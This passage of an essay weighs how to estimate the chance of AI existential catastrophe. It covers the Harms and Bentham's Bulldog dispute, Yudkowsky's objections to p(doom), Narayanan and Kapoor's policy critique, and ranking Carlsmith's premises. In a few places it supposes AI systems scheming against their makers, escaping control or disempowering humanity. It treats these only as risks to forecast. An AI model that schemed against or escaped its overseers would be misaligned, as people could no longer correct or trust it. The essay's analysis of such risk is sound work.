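Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, as Soares had accused Carlsmith. Bentham's Bulldog had answered in advance that his probabilities are conditional, but Harms thinks he did not take the conditions seriously enough, because several of his reasons for hope in the third step, such as training AI in many different environments, are versions of the ordinary training that has already failed by then. His 70% estimates for the second and third steps combine to a 91% chance of solving alignment, which sounds much bolder than two separate estimates of 70%.

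If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than it looked, so better methods are also less likely to work. Lowering the chance that they work from 70% to 40% doubles the final answer to 5.2%.

Harms also objects to the 60% for a shutdown. A shutdown requires the AI to do something frightening, and people to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned. At 80% each, these five conditions give a shutdown only a 33% chance, which would raise the original 2.6% to 4.3%. With both changes, the result is 8.7%. Here Harms is using the method he criticises, and his five conditions may well be linked, since people who are frightened enough to unite are also more likely to win and to keep a ban.

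He would prefer just two steps: people may never build superintelligence, and if they do, it may go well. Bentham's Bulldog's estimates then amount to 97% confidence that misaligned AI would not cause a catastrophe even if people built superintelligence. Readers can judge whether that is too high more easily from this single number than from five moderate-looking ones.

### A claim about the world or about confidence

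Bentham's Bulldog also called Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident. Harms answers that the book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He says that a non-expert who reads only this book and becomes as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject from one book.

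The distinction is sound, because a claim can be true even when nobody has good grounds to be sure of it. But the defence covers only part of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the outcome is an easy call, which is a claim about how confidently people can predict it. To support that, they need more than reasons to think that catastrophe is possible or even likely. One commenter on Harms's reply argued that a reader could accept all the main steps of the book's case and still think the conclusion has much more than a 1% chance of being false. *Book Review* agrees with the thesis if "probably" is added before "dies". *The title is reasonable*, which defends the book, says it would be great if people who believe that milder version argued for it publicly.

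Harms also replies that Bentham's Bulldog is very confident himself. A risk of 2.6% means odds of about 37 to 1 against catastrophe. Harms says this is more confident than the average expert, and much more confident than people the blogger respects, such as Eli Lifland. A commenter objected that the median in the large survey of AI researchers was 5%, and that superforecasters gave less than 1%. Harms replied that he had meant the factor of two between 2.6% and 5%. A gap that small is weak evidence of overconfidence, given how much such estimates depend on the wording of the question.

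Part of this dispute is over what "confident" means. Harms uses it for a probability close to 0 or 1. One commenter used it for an estimate with a narrow margin of error, and by that standard Bentham's Bulldog, who stresses how uncertain he is, is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. Another suspected that Bentham's Bulldog was measuring confidence by how far an estimate is from a sensible starting point. Giving an obscure blogger a 55% chance of winning the next presidential election, for example, would strike most people as wildly overconfident, even though 55% is close to 50%.

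The probability a reader starts with can matter more than anything in the book. Harms imagines that Yudkowsky begins at 80% and Bentham's Bulldog at 0.2%, and that the same evidence takes them to 99% and 5%. This is consistent with Bayes's rule. Evidence 25 times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false turns odds of 4 to 1 into 100 to 1, and odds of 1 to 499 into about 1 to 20. The two would then agree about the strength of the evidence, and to settle their dispute they would have to discuss why they started with such different probabilities.

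### Should an immature field keep everyone away from the extremes?

AI alignment is a young field, which is one reason to distrust both 99% and 2.6%. The person who asked the question in a 2023 discussion, *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities of extinction*, argued that researchers have no agreed theory and keep running into surprises. On this view, anything from 10% to 90% might be reasonable, but greater confidence would go beyond what anyone understands.

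This can't be right as a general rule. If only one of eleven outcomes can happen, they can't all have a probability of at least 10%, because the total would exceed 100%. Whether a claim deserves a moderate probability depends partly on how much it covers. "AI will cause human extinction in March 2041" deserves a very low probability, however immature the field is.

Ignorance doesn't lead to 50% either, because the result depends on how you divide the possible outcomes, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If you treat catastrophe and no catastrophe as equally likely, you get 50%. If you give equal weight to extinction, permanent loss of control and survival, the probability of catastrophe is 67%. If you then split survival into three outcomes and weight all five equally, it is 40%.

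Some pessimists think that not knowing what will happen is itself a reason to expect disaster. A reply in the 2023 discussion compares humanity to the pilot of an airliner who can control only the engines. The pilot can't predict where the plane will end up, but knows that it will stop somehow and that few of the ways of stopping are good. Another reply notes that most arrangements of the atoms in the solar system contain nothing of value to humans, so someone completely uncertain which arrangement will result should expect one of those.

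Another participant asked how we know that we are on the airliner. A ship that nobody can steer may just drift. Nobody is completely uncertain about the atoms either, because developers are trying to produce systems that people want, and the results so far are not random. The picture of a tiny safe target is strong evidence only if training is close to a blind shot. People who believe that training is fairly well aimed will see the same small target and worry much less.

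People can still be justifiably sure of something without a theory. People knew that ice melts in hot water long before anyone understood heat, because they had seen it happen many times. Nobody has seen what happens after people build superintelligence, so a person who wants to be 99% sure has neither a tested theory nor repeated experience and has to rely on the strength of the argument alone.

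It is also easy to misjudge how much evidence it takes to change a probability. Moving from 10% to 90% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81, and moving from 0.01% to 1% takes a ratio of 101. By this measure, two optimists who both say "very unlikely" but mean 0.01% and 1% disagree more than two people at 10% and 90%. Calling the whole range from 10% to 90% "moderate" also hides a lot of disagreement.

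### When informed people disagree

The range of expert opinion is another reason for moderation. If people who know as much as you do have reached very different answers, you may be the one who made a mistake. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends keeping two credences, one based on your own view of the evidence (say, 80%) and one that also takes other people's views into account (say, 60%). It suggests that the first is usually more useful to publish, because a reader who combined everyone's adjusted figures would count the most influential opinions several times.

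Giving even a little weight to someone else's view can change an extreme estimate a lot. If Bentham's Bulldog gave one fifth of the weight to an estimate of 30%, like Lifland's for Carlsmith's premises, his 2.6% would rise to about 8%. Someone at 99% who gave one fifth of the weight to 2.6% would fall to about 80%. Someone at 30% who gave the same weight to either of them would change their odds by a smaller factor.

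This kind of moderation doesn't favour the optimists. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% sure of everything an optimist needs to be true, which leaves a double-digit chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill responded that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he hadn't been arguing against one. He has a point, because general doubts can justify taking a 10% risk very seriously but can't justify 99% confidence in ruin.

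### When missing evidence counts

Harms thinks it makes no sense to hold a lack of proof against the thesis. If someone before telescopes had made a bad argument for a strange claim about the planets, the argument would not have made the claim any less likely than it already was. A commenter disagreed, saying that if leading experts write a whole book arguing for a claim and the evidence in it is still poor, that should count against the claim.

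Both can be right, depending on what the claim predicts. Suppose your credence in the thesis starts at 50%, and you think conclusive evidence would have appeared by now with 90% probability if the thesis were true and 5% if it were false. Finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, so your credence falls to about 10%. But if those probabilities were 10% and 1%, the ratio would be 0.90/0.99 and your credence would fall only to 48%. Harms accepts that an argument for doom would be in doubt if it predicted that all AI systems of Claude's size would be obviously sociopathic, but the book's thesis is about far more capable systems.

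The same test applies to the pessimists' own experience. Harms says that their pessimism comes from many years of looking for a solution to alignment and finding nothing. Suppose these researchers would have had a 40% chance of finding a workable solution by now if one existed. Someone who was initially 50% sure that no such solution exists should then be only 62.5% sure after their failure. To justify 99%, the researchers would have needed about a 99% chance of finding a solution if there was one. A commenter said that many other researchers also know of no proposal they trust but are far less sure of disaster. One reply was that those researchers put too much hope in solutions nobody has thought of. Whether they do depends on how thorough the search has been, and almost all of it took place without access to the kind of AI system it was about.

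### Doubt about the argument itself

Someone who finds the book's argument convincing still has to allow for a flaw that nobody has noticed. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the probability that an argument gives to its conclusion from the probability a person should give it after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had put this into a formula. If X is the catastrophe, then

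P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given an unsound argument) × P(unsound)

They were writing about tiny risks, such as the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

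A flaw rate of one in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also describe an accelerator at Brookhaven that ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. A corrected analysis still found the risk tiny.

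Ord and colleagues note that doubt has the opposite effect on very high estimates. Suppose the book's argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99% likely once people build superintelligence. This is also Harms's guess at Yudkowsky's view of what would happen without a breakthrough in alignment, though Yudkowsky himself declines to give a number. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 10% if it were not. Then

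P(X) = 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.792 + 0.020 = 0.812

The 10% is the hardest number to choose. Ord and colleagues say people have very little idea what the corresponding number for accelerators should be. If the argument fails because alignment is easy, the remaining risk might be 1%. If it fails because one step was worded too strongly, or because misuse is the greater danger, the risk could still be 50%.

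| Chance that the argument is sound | Overall risk if 1% remains when it is unsound | If 10% remains | If 50% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| 80% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 54.5% | 74.5% |

Suppose the argument has an 80% chance of being sound, and its conclusion has a 10% chance of being true even if the argument is unsound. Varying the 10% figure from 0% to 50% moves the total by only ten points, so the chance that the argument is sound matters more. To stay at 95% overall while keeping the 10% figure, a reader would have to be over 95% sure that a long argument about an unprecedented technology contains no serious mistake.

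The same calculation raises the optimist's estimate. If Bentham's Bulldog is 80% sure of the reasoning behind his 2.6% estimate, and would put the risk at 10% if that reasoning were wrong, his total is 0.026 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2, or 4.1%. If he would put it at 50% instead of 10%, his total is 12.1%, about three times as high. The choice of that number makes little difference to the pessimist's total.

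Additional arguments can reduce the doubt if they would not all fail for the same reason. Physicists at the accelerator in Geneva argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so the effects of natural collisions would reveal them, and that the remaining kinds would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed certain stars. Two independent arguments for the book's thesis, each with a 20% chance of being unsound, would both fail only 4% of the time. The overall risk would then be 0.99 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.04, or 95.4%. But the arguments from the red barn and the comparison with evolution both depend on the premise that training can't reliably produce the goals developers want. If that premise is wrong, both fail, so the doubt remains close to 20%.

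A person can also count the same doubt twice. If their 99% already allows for mistakes in the argument, multiplying it by 0.8 allows for them again. A participant in the 2023 discussion avoided this by saying where he had allowed for error. He put some conditional claims much closer to certainty, but kept his overall estimate at around 90% because his view as a whole might be wrong.

People who argue that AI is safe would find the demand for near-certainty just as hard to meet. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system can't help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. That part has only seven components, which the paper treats as independent and all necessary. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett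 and colleagues expect this to be very difficult, and harder still for a complete safety case, though separate arguments for the same claim might help. Their example concerns one kind of misuse of current AI. In a passage Quirk found persuasive, Yudkowsky and Soares make a weaker claim that fits this result. They say that even readers who can't tell whether the book's argument succeeds should see that it is "not an easy call that everything is going to be fine".

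## Refusing to give a number

Yudkowsky thinks that building superintelligence would almost certainly end in disaster, but he won't say how certain he is. Some people who think the danger is small also decline to give a p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His post reached 156 million views, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most people would take this for an expert estimate, although nobody has seen AI cause an extinction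 and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complained that the number makes a wild claim seem authoritative. Shendruk also misstated Hubinger's deadline as 2030. If the danger is constant, a 10% chance over four years is a 23% chance over ten, so the error more than doubles the forecast.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that an estimate of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives his estimate as 10–20%, and *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts it above 50%. The figures may come from different interviews or refer to different events, but people repeat them without saying which.

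### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky spent two decades asking people to stop trading invented dates for the arrival of AGI at parties, and he thinks p(doom) has taken over the same role. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the thread in which he gave five objections:

1. The probability of doom should depend on what people do about it.
2. People with the same number may have very different ideas of how things work.
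3. His intuitions about the risk are rough, and forcing them into numbers may damage them.
4. Most people lack the training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to give a meaningful number.
5. The number serves as a badge, like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the facts without pressure.

A made-up example illustrates the first two. Anna and Ben both put the risk at 21%, but they disagree about an international treaty to restrict AI.

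| | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 5% | 45% | 21% |
| Ben | 50% | 20% | 22% | 21% |

Anna thinks a treaty would reduce the risk by 40 percentage points, while Ben thinks it would reduce it by only 2. Anna should therefore campaign for a treaty, and Ben should look for something else to do. Neither could learn of this difference from the other's 21%.

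A low number can even convey the opposite of what a person believes. In a 2026 LessWrong post, a writer who is probably Max Harms calls p(doom) "a dumb meme" and describes meeting people whose number is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down. These people think caution is essential, but anyone who hears only the number may conclude that it's unnecessary.

For asteroids, the simple solution to this problem is to estimate the risk assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. A reader of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that AI has no such baseline. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions.

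One reply to Yudkowsky's first objection is to give more numbers. A commenter on his thread, who works on preventing an AI takeover, constantly estimates the risk under different conditions, such as whether AI systems scheme against their makers and whether a careful company has a three-year lead. Others have said that an overall figure is fine for most people, because one person's choices hardly change the overall risk. That is true of most people's private decisions, but a president or the head of an AI company can change the risk a good deal. Such a leader's public predictions matter too, because if the leader says rivals will never slow down, those rivals may conclude that the leader doesn't intend to slow down either.

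The third objection concerns Yudkowsky's intuitions about uncertainty, which he describes as rough log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. In base ten, odds of 1 to 1 are 0, 10 to 1 are 1, and 1,000 to 1 are 3. If a person's feeling is accurate to within one unit either way, a feeling of 0 covers probabilities from 9% to 91%, and a feeling of 3 covers 99.0% to 99.99%. The feeling is equally vague in both cases, but the second looks much more precise as a percentage.

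Several commenters thought the gains in clarity outweighed any damage to a person's intuitions, and one asked Yudkowsky for a longer defence. Another commenter compared a probability to the last sentence of an essay, which summarises the author's thinking but shows little of how the author got there.

Others have attributed a number to Yudkowsky despite his refusal to give one. The Cosmos Institute lists him at "roughly 95–100 percent". One person told him he had encouraged this with a post that described humanity's chance of success in terms of remote log-odds. He answered that the post was about fighting to change the odds and didn't include a figure for them.

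### Asking for a policy

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that is both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction than for their p(doom). One commenter, who expects superintelligence to escape human control whatever its makers do, answered that if the first dangerous systems need far more computing power than today's, the policy is a permanent worldwide halt that China and the United States enforce together. If somebody could build one for under $50 million using ideas that fit into a few papers, the commenter thought there may be no sufficient policy. A p(doom) would not have shown that this person's hopes depend on the cost of computing.

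Other commenters found the question confusing. One asked whether the policy would come from a treaty, an American regulator or a charity. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, to 1% or to zero. A third compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for the next fifty years. A defender of the question replied that if someone asks how to fix a door, nobody answers that a new hinge only has a certain probability of working.

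But AI is much harder to predict than a door, and "sufficient" does need a threshold here. Anna's treaty leaves a 5% risk, which one person would call success and another an emergency. Yudkowsky's question brings out people's reasoning better than p(doom) does, but answering it still involves probabilities.

### Numbers should come from numbers

Yudkowsky had these doubts before p(doom) became fashionable. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he advised against turning a gut feeling into a number and then calculating with it: "Numbers should come from numbers." A baseball player catches a ball without working out a probability for each place it could land, and would probably do worse by trying. Yudkowsky thought that the laws of probability still apply to the player, but that the calculation is too hard for a person.

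Yudkowsky's main example was a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator in Geneva. Like Ord and colleagues, the speaker allowed for a flaw in the safety analysis. He put the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000 or more, and the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in 1,000 or more as well. Yudkowsky accepted that the analysis might be wrong but objected to the figures, because they gave a shaky argument undue authority and made it seem that another physics paper could settle the matter, when that paper might be wrong too. He preferred to debate whether there should be a general rule against any experiment that nobody can prove safe.

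This standard would rule out most of the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument, because he reached them by judgement. But a probability calculated from data can also be worthless. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal discusses a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks that found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly happen. Extending that relationship to the whole human race gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this very seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation runs through seven more. The evidence has to bear on the question, and a long series of measurements doesn't guarantee that it does.

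Leaving a gut feeling without a number is not always safer, either. One reader of the 2008 essay argued, much as Carlsmith did, that it is better to guess at each part and multiply than to trust a feeling about the whole. Yudkowsky conceded that stating probabilities can expose mistakes about combined events and other inconsistencies, and he admitted to an inconsistency of his own. He would worry much more about a device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than about the collider. Yet he didn't think he could make a million statements as safe as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He left the conflict unresolved because making his beliefs consistent would not necessarily make them more accurate.

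### Too little confidence to answer

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda's reasons for declining to give an interviewer his p(doom). Nanda was "not particularly confident" in his answer, and he thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers falsely implies that they matter a lot.

Nanda's first reason concerns the amount of evidence behind a probability, which Keynes called its weight. Nanda may well have had a credence, but he didn't think it rested on enough evidence to be worth repeating. The person who posted Yudkowsky's thread suggests giving a range in such cases. Listeners then learn both the rough estimate and how uncertain it is, although a broadcaster may quote only the upper end.

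Doubt can also distort the number someone gives. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and feels that 99% confidence in anything would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed means to be humble, but in effect he assumes that anything he knows little about has at least a one in 20 chance of happening. titotal concludes that estimates of extinction risk confuse people more than they inform them. Ed might have done better to refuse to give a number, or to ask how often such eruptions happen.

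### Numbers that a government can't defend

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to basing policy on the numbers, but not to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise or for private decisions. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people reasons they can examine. If the two of them predicted an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor want people to do the same with forecasts about AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

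The first way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

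A forecaster could also rely on a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, though it has never happened, because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate how large an impact would have to be to kill everyone. For AI, some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a brain. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the machine.

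That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it below 0.12%. The participants' written explanations contained much the same speculation as ordinary conversations about superintelligent AI.

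A good track record doesn't help much either, in their view. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which one is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

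This goes too far, because their calculation assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, the first figure would fall to roughly 100,000. If every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, it would fall to roughly 1,000, which is a lot of work but possible. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, has joined a related project. According to Harford, it has AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses, though skill at predicting those might not carry over to predicting extinction.

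Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that policymakers understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose p(doom) was about a thousand times lower.

In 2024 they mainly argued that nobody could justify a number. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, departs further from the forecasters' views. In it they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. Calling AI a normal technology is itself a forecast of what AI will be like, which they now have to defend.

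### Does inaction need a number too?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if the risk is high.

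Suppose a restriction would mean giving up 1% of everything at stake but would reduce the risk of losing it all by a fifth. The restriction is worth having if the risk is above 5%, because a fifth of 5% is 1%. A government that weighs only losses and gains and rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not any official has written down a probability.

But governments weigh more than harms and benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom, and someone could accept that principle with a p(doom) of 5% or even 10%. The principle doesn't support their further claim that restrictions would probably make things worse. That claim is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, so it needs the same kind of evidence that they ask of others.

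Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asked them how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates their preferred policies could handle. She argued that people who call a risk "negligible" are forecasting too, but in a form that makes them hard to hold to account. Her example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same months, one magazine wrote that Moscow "probably" wouldn't attack, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and Al Jazeera published an article saying it would not happen. Readers would have struggled to combine those statements or to see opinion shifting.

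The invasion question had a deadline and a clear answer, and p(doom) has neither. For AI, Hickman proposes scoring people on questions that will have answers soon and putting less trust in those who keep being surprised. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are useful if they cover real effects, such as changes in employment, and not only exam scores.

Hickman also invented an example that supports her case in a way she didn't intend. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that would raise this estimate to one in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in 1,000 already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "tiny", "unlikely" and "rather worried".

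The Cosmos Institute essay goes further, arguing that a p(doom) of 30% has no content because no outcome could show it to be wrong. But that is true of any single forecast between 0 and 1, so it isn't a specific flaw of p(doom). The essay is more persuasive on what to do without a number. Governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches at once, start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and decide in advance which observed harms would make them do more.

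### What a rough answer tells the listener

Several commenters have argued that saying "I'm worried about AI" also suggests a probability but makes the listener guess it. One gave the example of researchers who seem cheerful and say the risk is "high", as a climate scientist might. When asked for a number, some of them reveal that they think AI is more likely than not to kill them and their children.

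The LessWrong writer who called p(doom) a dumb meme accepts vague statements, because everyone can tell they are vague, but objects that "40%" sounds clear while two people understand it differently. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things p(doom) can mean: the probability that AI kills us within ten years, that it kills us within two centuries, or that, if somebody builds AGI, we die soon afterward. The LessWrong writer knows people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but put their p(doom) at about zero, because they think the AI would keep a few thousand people alive.

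Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, says that even a rough number is useful. If everyone's number were between 10% and 90%, he would agree that arguing about 30% or 70% was a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, and some give figures like 0.1%. In one of his debates, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball less than 0.1%, which Shapira thinks explained most of their disagreement about policy. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would expect a measure that removes a tenth of it to lower it by five percentage points, while someone at 0.1% would expect a reduction of only a hundredth of a point. Confusion over the meaning of "doom" could easily explain a gap between 10% and 20%, but it seems unlikely to fully explain a gap this large.

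*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their p(doom) to decide what to discuss with them next. The writer would discuss the basic arguments with an AI company employee who answers 1%, but would move on to what people in that position should do if the employee answers 80%.

A p(doom) is less useful when the conversation stops at the number. The LessWrong writer imagines a natural pessimist called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. The evidence has multiplied his odds of survival by 11, but his p(doom) is still 90%, which sounds like a reason for despair. Someone who asked what had changed his mind would learn about the technique.

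### Objections to numbers and objections to forecasts

One way to tell whether an objection is really about numbers is to replace "20%" with "unlikely" and see whether it still applies.

| Objection | Target | Does it also apply to words? |
|---|---|---|
| "Doom" can mean many things | Undefined event | Yes |
| The risk depends on what people do | Undefined conditions | Yes |
| Equal numbers hide different reasons | Using one summary for a whole argument | Yes |
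| The evidence is too thin for an exact figure | False precision | Much less |
| Most people lack calibration training | False precision | Partly |
| The answer serves as a badge | Social pressure | Yes |
| Governments can't justify the estimate to the public | Lack of evidence | Yes |
| Putting intuitions into numbers distorts them | Numbers as such | Much less |

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against "10%" applies equally to that phrase, since a law that relied on it would need just as much justification. Defining the event, the deadline and the policy deals with the first two objections, and giving a range deals with much of the false precision, but neither would satisfy Narayanan and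 Kapoor, who want evidence.

Only the worry that numbers distort intuitions, which also motivates Yudkowsky's 2008 rule, is an objection to numbers as such. It is strongest for someone thinking alone, who may reason better without inventing a figure. It is weaker for an adviser, whose audience can't inspect the adviser's intuitions and has to decide how much to spend on the danger. An adviser who can't honestly offer a probability may still be able to say which premise seems most doubtful.

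## Ranking the premises instead of numbering them

People often compare two claims when putting a number on their confidence would sound odd. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two people who both claim a lost dog. "I am 65% confident that the dog is Paula's" sounds bizarre, but anyone who has heard both stories can say which is more convincing. Similarly, someone who won't put a probability on any premise about AI may still be more confident that people will build superhuman AI than that it will be hard to align.

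The mathematician Bernard Koopman argued in 1940 that such comparisons come before numbers. He called them an expression of "the primordial intuition of probability" and thought that mathematicians could construct numbers from them only under very special conditions. Keynes and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had taken similar views, according to *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, 2023). The paper adds that comparisons seem to be more reliable than numerical estimates and to change less over time. That would be useful for AI risk, since Carlsmith's overall estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, but his opinion of which premises were weakest may have been steadier.

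### De Finetti's rules

X ≿ Y means "X is at least as likely as Y", and X ≻ Y means "X is more likely than Y". Ω stands for something certain and ∅ for something impossible. In 1931 de Finetti proposed rules that a sensible set of comparisons should obey. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, groups them into four.

| Rule | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | You can compare any two claims, and the comparisons never run in a circle | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X; if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z |
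| Boundedness | Nothing is likelier than a certainty or less likely than an impossibility | Ω ≿ X ≿ ∅ |
| Non-triviality | A certainty is likelier than an impossibility | Ω ≻ ∅ |
| Additivity | Adding the same separate possibility to both sides doesn't change which is likelier | If Z is incompatible with X and with Y, then X ≻ Y exactly when (X or Z) ≻ (Y or Z) |

When you rank possibilities without numbers, a rule called additivity takes the place of adding probabilities. Suppose only one company can be the first to build superhuman AI, and you think OpenAI is more likely to be first than Google. You should then also think "OpenAI or Anthropic" is more likely than "Google or Anthropic", because Anthropic adds the same possibility to both sides. The rule also works in reverse, so you can remove Anthropic from both sides of the second comparison to get back the first.

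People sometimes break this rule. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they bet on whatever they think is more likely, adding yellow to both options has reversed their judgment of which is more likely. But they may instead dislike bets whose chances they don't know. Neth leaves such people out of his theory because no single set of probabilities could describe their choices.

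### One ranking, many totals

Carlsmith gives the catastrophe premise his highest credence, followed by incentives, then timelines and high-impact failures (tied), then alignment difficulty and disempowerment (tied). Suppose he had published only this ranking. The table shows his credences beside two invented sets that give the same ranking.

| Premise, supposing the earlier ones | Carlsmith | A more worried person | A less worried person |
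|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 95% | 99% | 50% |
| Incentives | 80% | 97% | 30% |
| Timelines | 65% | 95% | 20% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 90% | 10% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **70%** | **0.006%** |

The more worried person's total is over 11,000 times the less worried person's. Moving all six credences closer to 1 or to 0 while keeping their order can produce any total between 0% and 100%, so the same ranking is compatible with both near-certain doom and almost no danger.

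Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, ranked the catastrophe premise first and alignment difficulty and disempowerment last, as Carlsmith did. But Thorstad's overall probability is more than 200,000 times smaller, so the top and bottom of their rankings don't show how much they disagree.

A ranking can also hide the premise that people disagree about most. Disempowerment came last for the superforecasters and joint last for Carlsmith, although they gave it 5% and he gave it 40%, their largest proportional disagreement. The rankings do show their disagreement about the catastrophe premise, which came first for Carlsmith but fourth for the superforecasters.

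### What the order settles

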